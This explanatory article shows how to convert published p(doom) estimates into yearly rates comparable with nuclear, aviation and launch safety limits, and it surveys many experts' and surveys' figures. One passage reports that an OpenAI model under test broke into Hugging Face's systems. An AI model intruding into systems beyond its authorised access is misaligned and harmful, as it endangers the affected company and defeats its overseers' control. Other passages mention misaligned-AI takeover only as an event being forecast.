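# Converting Probabilities of AI Catastrophe into Rates Comparable with Risk Thresholds

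## What a probability of AI catastrophe and a risk threshold measure

People who work on artificial intelligence often put a single percentage on the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. This percentage is informally called p(doom), short for "probability of doom". A risk threshold is a stated limit on how likely a harm of a given severity may be. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants set these limits per unit of activity, such as an hour of flight or a year of operation. The two numbers look alike, and people often divide one by the other as if they had the same unit.

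Suppose that somebody puts p(doom) at 10%, and that the limit is one in a million per year, a figure which Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, found many regulators using for the risk of death to an individual. Ten per cent is 100,000 times one in a million, so AI looks 100,000 times too dangerous. The division is correct, but the conclusion does not follow, because the limit covers one year and the 10% covers some span that nobody has named. If the span is ten years, 10% comes to about 1.05% a year and the ratio drops to about 10,500. If the span is a century, the yearly figure is about 0.105% and the ratio about 1,050. (These ratios, like the other worked figures below, are illustrative arithmetic and come from no publication. They assume that the danger is the same in every year.)

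The correction doesn't change the conclusion here, because 1,050 times the limit is still far over it, but it can in other cases. Suppose p(doom) is 1% over a century and the limit is one in ten thousand per year, the level above which the UK's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable. Dividing the 1% directly by the limit gives a ratio of 100, while converting it to an annual rate first gives a ratio of almost exactly one.

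Even when the periods match, the comparison is not entirely fair, because both limits concern the death of one person, while p(doom) concerns everybody.

### The terms, with a bicycle

The owner of a bicycle left on a city street every night might estimate a 20% chance that someone will steal it within five years. That 20% is a *cumulative probability*, the chance that an event happens at least once within a given span of time. The span is called the *reference period*, which here is five years. Extending the reference period either raises the cumulative probability or leaves it unchanged.

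The *hazard rate* is the chance of the event per unit of time, given that it has not yet happened. If the danger to the bicycle is the same every year, its hazard rate is a little over 4% a year. This rate applies only to bicycles that have not yet been stolen, so of 1,000 such bicycles, thieves would take about 44 in the first year but only about 37 in the fifth, when fewer are left.

Rates are usually stated per year, but another unit is sometimes more natural. If the bicycle stands outdoors on 100 nights a year, its owner could equally state the risk as about 0.04% per night outdoors. The night outdoors is then the *exposure unit*, the amount of activity over which the rate is measured. Aviation regulators use the flight-hour. For AI, the candidates include the release of a new model and the company-month, which is one AI company operating for one month.

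A *conditioning event* is something that an estimate takes as given. Suppose the owner thinks there is a 60% chance of theft on any trip where she forgets the lock. The overall risk can still be small if she seldom forgets. If there is a 5% chance that she forgets on a given trip, forgetting contributes only 3 percentage points to the risk of theft on that trip. Similarly, a p(doom) conditional on an event such as superhuman AI being built is a different quantity from one without that condition.

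A *risk threshold* is like the limit set by an insurer who refuses to cover any bicycle with more than a 5% chance of theft per year. The owner's bicycle is just inside that limit, because the 20% chance of theft covers more than a year. Comparing the 20% directly with the 5% would wrongly suggest that the risk is four times the limit.

Comparing a cumulative probability with a limit on annual risk is like comparing a distance with a speed. We can't tell whether someone who walked twenty kilometres went faster than five kilometres an hour until we know how long the walk took. Similarly, a cumulative probability builds up over time, and the hazard rate is how fast it builds up. A danger that stayed exactly at the regulator's limit of one in a million per year would reach a 10% cumulative probability after about 105,000 years. A 10% probability with no stated period is therefore consistent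 with meeting the limit and with exceeding it ten-thousandfold.

A cumulative probability of catastrophe differs from an annual risk limit as a distance differs from a speed. Hardly anyone confuses kilometres with kilometres per hour, because the units are written down. Probabilities have no unit, so when a writer omits "per year" from the limit, nothing looks missing. Unlike a distance, a probability can't exceed 100%, so dividing a cumulative probability by the number of years only approximates the annual probability. The approximation is good for small probabilities and poor for large ones.

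### Where p(doom) came from

The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have been the first to use the expression, in a May 2009 comment on LessWrong, a forum that hosted many early debates about AI risk. The L'Express article *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité* also dates it to 2009 and credits the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularizing it. The expression spread further in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and prominent researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton began to warn publicly about where the technology was heading.

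P(doom) has always been an incomplete shorthand. *Here's how AI could kill us all*, from Axios, explains it to general readers as a best guess, and adds that some people use "doom" to mean extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. The article also lists estimates from five well-known figures, but gives no time period for any of them.

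The estimate that brought the term into general news did specify a time period. In the second week of September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused both Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, a colleague who stayed, then wrote on X that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade", as CBS News reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Coxon's post had drawn 164.8 million views by the time Tom's Guide published *How AI 'Could kill us all'* that week.

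Insiders had been giving such warnings for years. In his *Financial Times* column of 23 September 2026, Tim Harford called P(doom) "suddenly mainstream" and admitted that the reason was unclear. He suggested the timing might explain it, since in July an OpenAI model under test had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. He also suggested, not quite seriously, the exclamation mark in Hubinger's post. Both guesses are plausible, and neither is easy to test. The 10% figure was quickly misreported. L'Express attributes it to Coxon, although Hubinger gave it. Hubinger's "more than" was also dropped, which turned a lower bound into an estimate.

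Some critics think these figures are not worth converting. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay that AI as Normal Technology reposted in 2026, argues that p(doom) presents vague intuitions as quantities, and that policymakers should know that no validated model or method supports them. Hinton, who has himself offered 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone giving such a number is making a wild guess. This objection is serious, and changing the unit does not answer it, since a guess over ten years becomes a guess per year. If p(doom) is worthless, it should not be compared with a safety limit at all, but anyone who gives it even a little weight should still compare it correctly.

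Harford makes the narrower complaint that forecasts of catastrophe are vague. He recalls that Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, dealt with vague experts by tying their forecasts to an objective measure, setting a deadline, and waiting. Waiting is of limited use for a forecast of human extinction, since nobody would be left to check it, but the forecast can still have a measure and a deadline. Harford describes a project involving Tetlock, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, that supplies both. In it, AI systems estimate the chance that AI causes losses of specified sizes by specified years. They put the chance of AI killing around a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Whether or not AI systems can forecast such disasters reliably, a reader can convert these estimates into rates without first guessing what they mean.

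### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold is a limit on acceptable danger, set before anyone has a finished product to defend. In the founding text on such limits for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems), Koessler and colleagues define a threshold by the likelihood of a harm and its severity. In their example, the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. Companies in other industries usually estimate the risk of what they are about to do and compare it with the limit. If the estimate is too high, they add safety measures and estimate again.

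AI companies mostly use *capability thresholds* instead of risk thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to give usable instructions for acquiring a biological weapon, at which a model's developer must take further safety measures. It doesn't include the likelihood of harm. Whether such a model leads to deaths also depends on how many people want to misuse it, whether they can get access to it, and how well society has prepared, so two models with the same ability can carry very different risks. Compute thresholds, such as the EU AI Act's line at 10^25 training operations, are an even less direct measure of risk, because computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

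We therefore cannot say whether a p(doom) of 10% is above or below a capability threshold, over any period, because the threshold contains no probability. The terminology makes this easy to miss. Koessler and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 2023 safety framework used the name "risk thresholds" for limits defined by what a model can do.

Their own proposal combines the two kinds of threshold. A company or regulator would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then model how a given ability could lead to harm. From this it would find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit without added safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold, and engineers test for it, which is far easier than measuring risk. One advantage of starting from risk is that cyberattacks and biological weapons can be measured in the same unit, such as expected deaths. Another is that a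 company can't wait to see the result before deciding what is acceptable.

Estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe are unreliable because there are few past incidents to learn from, experts poorly understand why AI systems fail, and a company that must stay below a threshold has an incentive to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not yet determine them.

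They also recognize that a risk threshold for AI would need its own time period. They suggest twelve months, which fits the business year, but note that this would exclude a group that needed several years to develop a biological weapon. A shorter period also requires a lower threshold, because it contains only a fraction of the overall risk.

Two years later, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that developers still use capability thresholds as a stand-in for risk. This approach mainly captures whether a harm is possible and often neglects the external circumstances that determine how likely it is. Some companies do not release a model that crosses a threshold, while others apply a particular tier of security measures. Many leave out the safety margin that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires. Methods for quantifying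 the risk remain immature, and the paper finds no relevant historical data on loss of control over AI, the scenario that many people have in mind when they state a p(doom). In aviation, by contrast, the regulator rather than the manufacturer sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

People who compare p(doom) with a safety limit often borrow the limit from aviation or nuclear power, probably because AI has few numerical limits of its own. A borrowed limit has its own exposure unit and definition of harm, and anyone applying it to AI has to account for both.

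### The order of the work

Comparing a probability of AI catastrophe with a risk threshold requires knowing which event the probability covers, over what period, and on what condition. It also requires knowing what the threshold counts and whose deaths it includes. The probability can then be converted to a yearly rate. The simple conversion assumes that the danger is spread evenly over the years, so it needs adjusting if the estimate depends on advanced AI arriving or if the danger is concentrated in a few years. A threshold set per model release or per company-month also requires a change of exposure unit. The last step is to judge how far to rely on the converted figure, given how loosely people arrive at the original estimate. The same steps apply to comparisons that other people have published.

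## Finding the event, period and condition behind a published estimate

Anyone converting an estimate of AI catastrophe needs the answers to five questions, and few published figures come with all of them:

- What event does the probability cover? Common answers are the death of every human, the death of at least a tenth of humanity, and a lasting loss of human control over the future.
- On what dates does the period start and end?
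- What does the estimate take as given, such as the arrival of superhuman AI?
- What does it assume governments and companies will do about the danger?
- Is it one person's view, or the median or mean of a group's answers?

The answers are often in the original wording and missing from the lists that circulate afterwards.

### Estimates by individuals

Lists of p(doom) estimates usually put Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, at about 50%. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from If Anyone Builds It, reproduces two more exact estimates he gave in 2023. He estimated a 20% probability that most humans die within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 46% probability that humanity has "somehow irreversibly messed up our future" within the same ten years.

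Both numbers come from the same person and have the same period and condition, so they differ only because they describe different events. Only the 20% is about deaths, so only it can be compared with a limit on deaths. The ten years start when powerful AI arrives, and nobody knows yet when that will be, so a rate per calendar year would need a separate estimate of that date. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Christiano warned of "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. This warning gives an event and a rough period but no probability, so it can't be converted into a rate.

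Evan Hubinger's post of 8 September 2026 gives a probability of at least 10% that AI will kill all humans "within the next decade", which runs to September 2036. He attached no condition, so the figure already allows for the possibility that nobody builds an AI capable of this. Because 10% is a lower bound, any rate calculated from it is also a minimum.

The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* cites Geoffrey Hinton's earlier estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that advanced AI ends humanity within 30 years. In 2024 he also put the risk above 50%. The two figures are compatible because the higher one was his own impression, while the lower one also took account of other people's views. In September 2026 he told the BBC that 10% was not unreasonable. Harford reports this remark without a time period, while NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* adds "potentially within a decade".

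If NDTV has the period right, Hinton's estimate of the yearly danger has gone up, even though the 2026 figure matches the bottom of his old range. A 10% chance in ten years is about 1.05% a year, while 10% to 20% in 30 years is only about 0.35% to 0.74% a year. The yearly rates here and below are again illustrative arithmetic, assuming equal danger in every year. Hinton himself considers such numbers guesswork, so relying heavily on this comparison would be unwise.

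Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Axios put the estimate in a headline. He gave no time period, and his wording could cover anything from mass unemployment to extinction.

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk from unaligned AI at one in ten over the next hundred years, to about 2120. People often quote this as a risk "this century", which raises the annual rate slightly, from roughly 0.11% to 0.13%. The event he estimated is broader than extinction, because it includes anything that permanently destroys humanity's potential, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Unusually, Ord also stated his assumptions about policy. He allowed for people taking the risk more seriously in future, and wrote that assuming business as usual would have made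 his estimates substantially higher.

In 2023, an interviewer asked Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, for the probability that she herself would die from AI before 2100. She said about 20%, "off the top of my head". Many safety limits apply to one particular person's risk of death, so the event she estimated is better suited to comparison with them than the events in most of the famous estimates.

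### What an estimate assumes about policy

Two forecasters can agree about how dangerous AI is and still publish different numbers, because one expects strict regulation and the other expects none. The If Anyone Builds It page objects to p(doom) partly for this reason. Somebody might give a high figure because they think the world can't prevent a catastrophe, or because they think it could but won't, and a single number doesn't distinguish the two.

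Low estimates can also depend on unstated conditions. A reader of commentator Richard Hanania's newsletter pointed out that some optimists must be expecting governments to ban or restrict AI. Citing their low forecasts as a reason not to regulate would then be circular.

A few people state the assumption behind their estimate. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk of human extinction within three years at 70% if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Hubinger's 10% includes futures in which governments step in, so the two numbers don't show how far he and Williams disagree about the technology.

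*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows how much the assumption matters. In late 2025 it surveyed 272 experts, who rated 24 kinds of AI risk both under business as usual and with pragmatic safeguards in place. A catastrophic outcome meant something like more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses between 2025 and 2030. The experts judged 18 of the 24 risks more than 10% likely to have such an outcome under business as usual, but only five with safeguards.

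NDTV reported the business-as-usual result as a 10% chance that AI causes catastrophic harm. This omits the "more than" and treats 18 separate risks as one. Even the correct figures shouldn't be compared with a limit on deaths, because a purely financial loss would count as catastrophic.

### Forecasting groups

Organised forecasters usually answer a written question, so the event and the end date are on record, but the wording still needs careful reading. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* presents a survey of AI experts from May and June 2026. It defines a catastrophe as the death, within a five-year period, of more than 10% of the people alive at its start. The five years are part of the event's definition, while the reference period runs to 2030, 2050 or 2100. Spreading the 2100 forecast over five years instead of the full reference period would give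 a rate about 15 times too high.

The experts gave separate forecasts of this catastrophe, with AI as the direct cause, for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. For slow progress, the median probabilities were 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. For rapid progress, they were 1%, 5% and 10%. The institute describes the gap as roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the gap for 2030 is more than twelvefold. The 10% applies only if progress is rapid, so quoting it alone would exaggerate the overall forecast.

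The experts also considered a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050, and their median probability was 62%. A journalist could therefore report the experts' estimate of the chance of an AI disaster by 2050 as 62%, 5% or 1%, all from the same survey.

In 2022 the institute ran a tournament for 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. The superforecasters' median forecast for the period to 2100 was 0.38% for AI causing human extinction and 2.13% for AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. Experts in the field put extinction at 3%. When the superforecasters assumed that human-level or transformative AI arrives by 2070, their extinction forecast more than quadrupled.

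Samotsvety, another group of forecasters, gave a much higher probability of 25% that misaligned AI will take over by 2100, on the condition that no other catastrophe comes before AI is advanced enough to attempt a takeover. A takeover need not kill a tenth of humanity, so the 25% and the 2.13% are probabilities of different events. The forecasters probably do disagree about the danger, but the difference between the two figures doesn't measure how much.

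The Automatic AI Risks Outlook estimates the probability that about a tenth of the world's population will die. Harford reports the Outlook's figures for AI and its 8.5% estimate for a catastrophe from any cause by 2050. Only the AI figures should be compared with a limit on AI risk.

| Estimate | Event | Period | Taken as given | Policy response | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, over 10% | AI kills all humans | September 2026 to September 2036 | Nothing stated | Not stated | One person, as a minimum |
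| Hinton, 10–20% | AI ends humanity | 30 years | Nothing stated | Not stated | One person, allowing for others' views |
| Amodei, 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated | Nothing stated | Not stated | One person |
| Christiano, 20% | Most humans die | Ten years from powerful AI | Powerful AI exists | Not stated | One person |
| Christiano, 46% | Humanity irreversibly damages its future | Ten years from powerful AI | Powerful AI exists | Not stated | One person |
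| Ord, 10% | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | 100 years from 2020 | Nothing stated | Allows for greater efforts | One person |
| Samotsvety, 25% | Takeover by misaligned AI | 2022 to 2100 | No earlier catastrophe | Not stated | Group of 13 forecasters |
| 2022 tournament, 0.38% and 3% | AI causes human extinction | 2022 to 2100 | Nothing stated | Not stated | Medians of superforecasters and experts |
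| 2022 tournament, 2.13% | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2022 to 2100 | Nothing stated | Not stated | Median of superforecasters |
| 2026 expert panel, 2% and 10% | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2026 to 2100 | Slow or rapid AI progress by 2030 | Not stated | Median of experts |
| Automatic AI Risks Outlook, under 0.5% and under 5% | AI kills about 10% of people | 2026 to 2030 and to 2050 | Nothing stated | Not stated | AI systems |

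### The AI Impacts surveys

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. Its page for *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in the latest survey, from 2024.

In 2016 the researchers estimated the long-run effect of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. They divided 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a median of 5% for the worst outcome, and AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) reports the same median from a 2022 survey. Respondents were asked to assume that such machines will exist, and the question had no time limit, so the 5%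 is conditional on that assumption and doesn't cover a specific period.

The 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), kept this question and also gave each respondent one of three others at random. The basic version asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or similarly severe and lasting disempowerment. The second version added "within the next 100 years". The third asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by a human inability to control advanced AI. About 15% of the researchers contacted took part.

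| Survey | Question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | AI advances, no period | 149 | 5% | 15.7% |
| 2022 | Inability to control AI, no period | 162 | 10% | 20.5% |
| 2023 | AI advances, no period | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| 2023 | AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| 2023 | Inability to control AI, no period | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The 100-year version gave the same median as the version with no period. Its mean was 1.8 percentage points lower, but a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten, by an illustrative calculation from the published standard deviations.

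Perhaps the researchers thought that nearly all of the danger would come within a century, so a 100-year limit would exclude very little. This is plausible, since their combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047. Or many of them may have had a probability of extinction from AI in mind and given it without paying much attention to the period.

The question about control supports the second explanation. Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction by any route. Yet the respondents who received that question gave a higher median and a mean 3.2 points higher, and chance would produce such a gap less than one time in a hundred. Respondents evidently didn't apply the wording with strict logic, so the equal medians don't establish that they expected the danger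 within a century. A ten-year version would have been a better test, but the 2023 survey didn't include one.

In *FAQ*, her guide to the survey's methods, Grace concludes more modestly that if the chance is 5% within 100 years, it must be at least 5% for all time. This is sound, but an undated 5% can't be assumed to fall within any particular period, so the answer with a deadline is the one to convert. A probability of 5% over 100 years comes to about 0.05% a year, while the mean of 14.4% comes to about 0.16%. The mean is so much higher because a minority of respondents gave very large numbers.

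Reporters sometimes confuse the mean with the median. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* calls 5% the "mean prediction" for both the undated and the 100-year version, but it was the median for both.

AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the team invited 19,874 researchers, about 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after the team removed people invited by mistake. The median answer to the basic question, which specified no period, was 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. The team thinks the sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to at the venues that supplied the names.

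The doubling of the median in a year overstates the change. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few more respondents choose 10%. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the wording. In the new survey, 51% did, with the three wordings combined. The mean on the basic question rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Over any fixed period, a yearly rate would double if based on the median but rise by about a seventh if based on the mean.

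Changing the question and the audience can have a much larger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard that reused the basic question but added the word "unimpeded" in brackets. Before the event, the median answer fell in the 40–60% range. The added word may have led people to imagine AI without regulation, but the audience had also chosen to attend, and the paper suggests several other reasons for the difference. Anyone quoting a figure from this survey therefore needs to state the extra condition and describe the audience.

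### How a period gets lost

Hubinger's estimate has a clear period, but the Los Angeles Times changed it in the summary above *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* The summary gives a more than 10% chance that AI could wipe out humanity "this decade" and attributes the estimate to Anthropic researchers in general. The article itself correctly attributes the estimate to Hubinger and gives the period as "within the next decade".

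"The next decade" means the ten years after his post, whereas "this decade" had less than three years and four months left. A 10% chance is about 1.05% a year over ten years, but about 3.1% a year over the time left before 2030. The summary therefore roughly tripled the implied yearly risk while keeping the same percentage. At 1.05% a year, the chance of extinction before 2030 would be about 3.4%.

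Shendruk (2026) makes a similar mistake in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, which criticises the figure. She quotes Hubinger's post in full, then describes the estimate as a greater than 10% chance "by 2030". If that includes all of 2030, the rate is about 2.4% a year. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* opens with extinction "within the decade", then correctly gives Hubinger's estimate as "within 10 years".

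The confusion comes partly from the word "decade", which can mean any ten years or the ten years that began in 2020. Jacob Coxon's resignation post probably added to it. He wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", which gives a deadline but no probability. Combining Coxon's deadline with Hubinger's percentage produces an estimate that neither man gave.

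### What to do when a field is empty

The first step is to look for the original statement. A report that gives no period may be summarising an interview in which the speaker gave one, and a second report can help locate that interview. Checking the BBC interview should settle the difference between Harford and NDTV over Hinton's 10%. Until someone does, "within a decade" should be attributed to NDTV.

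If the original has no period either, an analyst can calculate the rate for a short and a long period and publish both. Ten years is a reasonable short period because Hubinger used it, and 100 years is a reasonable long one because Ord and AI Impacts used it. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of human extinction at about 50% without giving a period. His figure comes to about 6.7% a year over ten years and 0.69% a year over 100.

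If both rates are above the limit, or both are below it, the missing period doesn't affect the result. Irving's rate would be far above one in a million per year with either period. If the limit falls between the two rates, the comparison is inconclusive, and choosing a period in the middle would only hide the fact that the period is a guess. The same method works when it is unclear whether a source's survey figure is a median or a mean, if both numbers are available.

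A missing event is harder to deal with. Amodei's 25% chance of things going very badly comes to about 2.8% a year over ten years or 0.29% a year over 100, but we can't tell from either rate how many people he expected to die. Extinction would certainly count as things going very badly, so he can have given it a probability of at most 25%. We could use a maximum to show that a risk is below a limit, but not that it is above one, so this estimate doesn't support a claim that AI exceeds a limit on deaths.

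When an estimate states no condition, an analyst should treat it as unconditional only if the wording allows it, and should record that as an assumption. If the estimate in fact assumes superhuman AI, reading it as unconditional will make the risk look too high. If the source doesn't specify a policy response, the analyst should record it as "not stated" rather than guess it from the speaker's reputation.

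Some estimates should not be converted. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, gave a p(doom) of 50% in 2024 "given an undefined time period". That could mean a 50% chance over ten years or over ten thousand years, and the yearly rates for those two periods differ about a thousandfold. Using 10 and 100 years would put limits on the estimate that Mostaque chose not to set. It is better to quote the estimate as he gave it and leave the rate blank.

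## Finding what a safety limit counts, and for what harm

Before comparing a safety limit with an estimate of p(doom), we have to know which unit of activity the limit covers, whom or what it protects, and which harm it concerns. Regulators usually specify all three in writing, but people who quote a limit elsewhere often leave some of them out.

Limits proposed for AI can omit the time period they cover. Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, argue that AI developers should have to show that their risks stay below limits set by a regulator. One limit they give as an illustration, a 1 in 100,000 chance of AI systems escaping human control, has no time period. A developer that ran a 1 in 100,000 risk every year would reach about 1 in 5,000 over twenty years, and it is unclear whether that would comply.

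Older industries define their safety limits more exactly. In the table below, the UK figures come from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), and the US figures come from *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, a forum post that collects limits from many industries.

| Limit | Figure | Unit | Whom or what it covers | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK nuclear, individual risk | 1 in 10,000 (level); 1 in a million (objective) | Year | One person, on or off the site | Death from a radiation accident at the site |
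| UK nuclear, large accident | 1 in 100,000 (level); 1 in 10 million (objective) | Year | Everyone whom accidents at one site could kill | 100 or more deaths |
| US reactor core damage | 1 in 10,000 | Reactor-year | One reactor | Damage to the core, with or without deaths |
| US aviation | 1 in a billion | Flight-hour | Failures of an aircraft's systems | Usually loss of the aircraft, with multiple deaths |
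| US launches, overall | 1 in 10,000 | Launch | The public as a whole | Casualties |
| US launches, individual | 1 in a million | Launch | The most endangered member of the public | Becoming a casualty |
| US air pollutants | 1 in 10,000; 1 in a million | Lifetime | People living near the plant; the general public | Cancer |

"One in a million" appears three times in the table, as a risk per year, per launch and per lifetime. Over a 70-year life, one in a million per year adds up to about 70 in a million, so the lifetime pollution limit for the general public is about 70 times stricter than the yearly nuclear objective. The pollution limit also counts cases of cancer rather than deaths. (This and the other worked figures below are illustrative arithmetic unless a source is named.) Some building codes set targets over 50 years, and some electronic safety systems have limits per demand, meaning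 each time the system has to act.

### Nuclear limits in the UK

ONR sets two figures for each risk, a "basic safety level" and a much lower "basic safety objective". They reflect a British approach that sorts risks into three bands. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, from the national workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explains this approach for industrial sites with major accident hazards. In the top band the risk is intolerable, and the operator must reduce it almost regardless of cost. In the middle band the operator must show that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. In the lowest band, following established good practice may be enough.

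An activity that exposes someone to a risk of 1 in 100,000 per year is therefore at ten times the objective but does not necessarily break any rule. Because the level and the objective differ by a factor of 100, anyone who says that AI exceeds "the nuclear limit" a thousandfold needs to specify which figure they mean.

The individual in these limits is usually hypothetical. ONR's example is someone who lives on the boundary of a nuclear site and has the habits that would expose them most. Most of the population is at much lower risk than this person. Extinction, however, would kill everyone, so the most exposed person and the average person face the same risk from it.

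The unit also needs checking. Koessler and colleagues give the British figures per plant-year, but ONR's table gives them per year for accidents at the site. A site can contain more than one plant, so if the same limit applied to each plant instead of the site, someone living beside two reactors could face twice the risk.

The approach began with the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, led by Sir Frank Layfield. In 1986 he recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of individual and social risk, and wrote that public opinion should underlie the evaluation. HSE later extended the approach beyond nuclear power, as its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* describes, so there is a precedent for applying a nuclear limit to another industry. However, none of those other industries threatened everybody at once. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*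 (2026) is a new edition of the underlying principles, issued for consultation, so the figures may change and a comparison should name the edition it uses.

### Limits in the United States

The American limit of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year is for damage to a reactor's core. Such damage may kill no one, because the containment building may keep the radioactive material inside. The separate figure for a large release is ten times lower, at 1 in 100,000 per year. The core damage limit also applies to each reactor separately, so a country with 100 reactors, each exactly at the limit, would expect a damaged core about once a century. Comparing p(doom) with this limit therefore compares the death of everyone with damage to one reactor's core.

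The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also has a safety goal of 0.1%, which a footnote in *Affirmative safety* explains is 0.1% of certain other risks that Americans already face, not a probability over some span of time. The paper's main text describes the goal only as keeping the risk of fatalities from reactor accidents below 0.1%. If the background risk of dying in an accident is 5 in 10,000 per year, the goal allows a nuclear plant to add 5 in 10 million per year. Reading 0.1% as a yearly probability would make the goal look 2,000 times more lenient than it is. According to *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, the absolute figures derived from the goal are still based on background risks from the 1980s.

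The Federal Aviation Administration, quoted by Koessler and colleagues, applies aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour to "failure conditions which would prevent continued safe flight and landing". A failure condition is one way an aircraft's systems can fail, such as a total loss of the flight controls. The wording suggests that the limit applies to each condition rather than to the whole aircraft. If an aircraft had 100 such conditions, all exactly at the limit, their combined probability would be one in 10 million per flight-hour. That figure would still exclude crashes with other causes, such as pilot error, so one in a billion is not the accepted chance of a crash.

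The aviation limit of one in a billion is per hour, whereas the British objective for individual risk is one in a million per year. A danger that continued day and night at the aviation limit would come to nearly 9 in a million per year, which is above the British objective. Anyone applying the aviation figure to AI systems that run around the clock has to make this conversion first.

Launches have one limit for the person most at risk and another for the public as a whole. The limit for the public is 1 in 10,000, which launch operators interpret as an expected number of casualties. They calculate that number by multiplying the number of people hurt or killed in each possible accident by its probability and adding the results. A 1 in 10,000 chance of one casualty would reach this limit, and so would a 1 in a million chance of 100 casualties. An accident that killed all eight billion people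 on Earth would reach it at a probability of about 1 in 80 trillion per launch.

### What existing limits imply for extinction

None of these limits refers to extinction, so comparing them with p(doom) means applying them to a harm they were not written for. Limits on individual risk need very little extrapolation. If the probability of human extinction in a given year is q, everyone alive has at least a probability q of dying that year from the same cause. A rule that nobody may face a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per year therefore also limits q to 1 in 10,000.

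The individual's risk can be higher than q, because AI might kill some people without killing everyone. A disaster that killed a random tenth of humanity would add a tenth of its probability to each person's risk.

ONR's targets for large accidents cap q more tightly, by the same reasoning. Extinction would kill 100 or more people, so q would have to stay below 1 in 100,000 per year to meet the level and below 1 in 10 million per year to meet the objective.

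The choice between these limits can decide a comparison. The 2022 superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 is about 1 in 20,000 per year, if the danger is the same every year. That is half of ONR's limit for individual risk, but five times its limit for accidents with 100 or more deaths. Someone could therefore quote ONR accurately to call the estimate either tolerable or intolerable, depending on which limit they chose.

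ONR's limits apply to accidents at a single site, while p(doom) usually covers every AI developer. Since everybody would be exposed to every developer, whereas few people live beside several nuclear sites, the individual cap is most useful as a test of the total danger a person faces from AI. It doesn't show how much of that danger any one company is allowed to cause.

The reasoning fails for catastrophes in which people survive. Christiano's 46% and the AI Impacts medians both include such outcomes. An individual-risk limit applies only to the part of such an estimate that involves deaths, and the size of that part can't be determined from the published number. Permanent disempowerment might be almost as bad as extinction, or worse, but nuclear regulators have never had to equate it to a number of deaths.

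### Whether deaths should be added up

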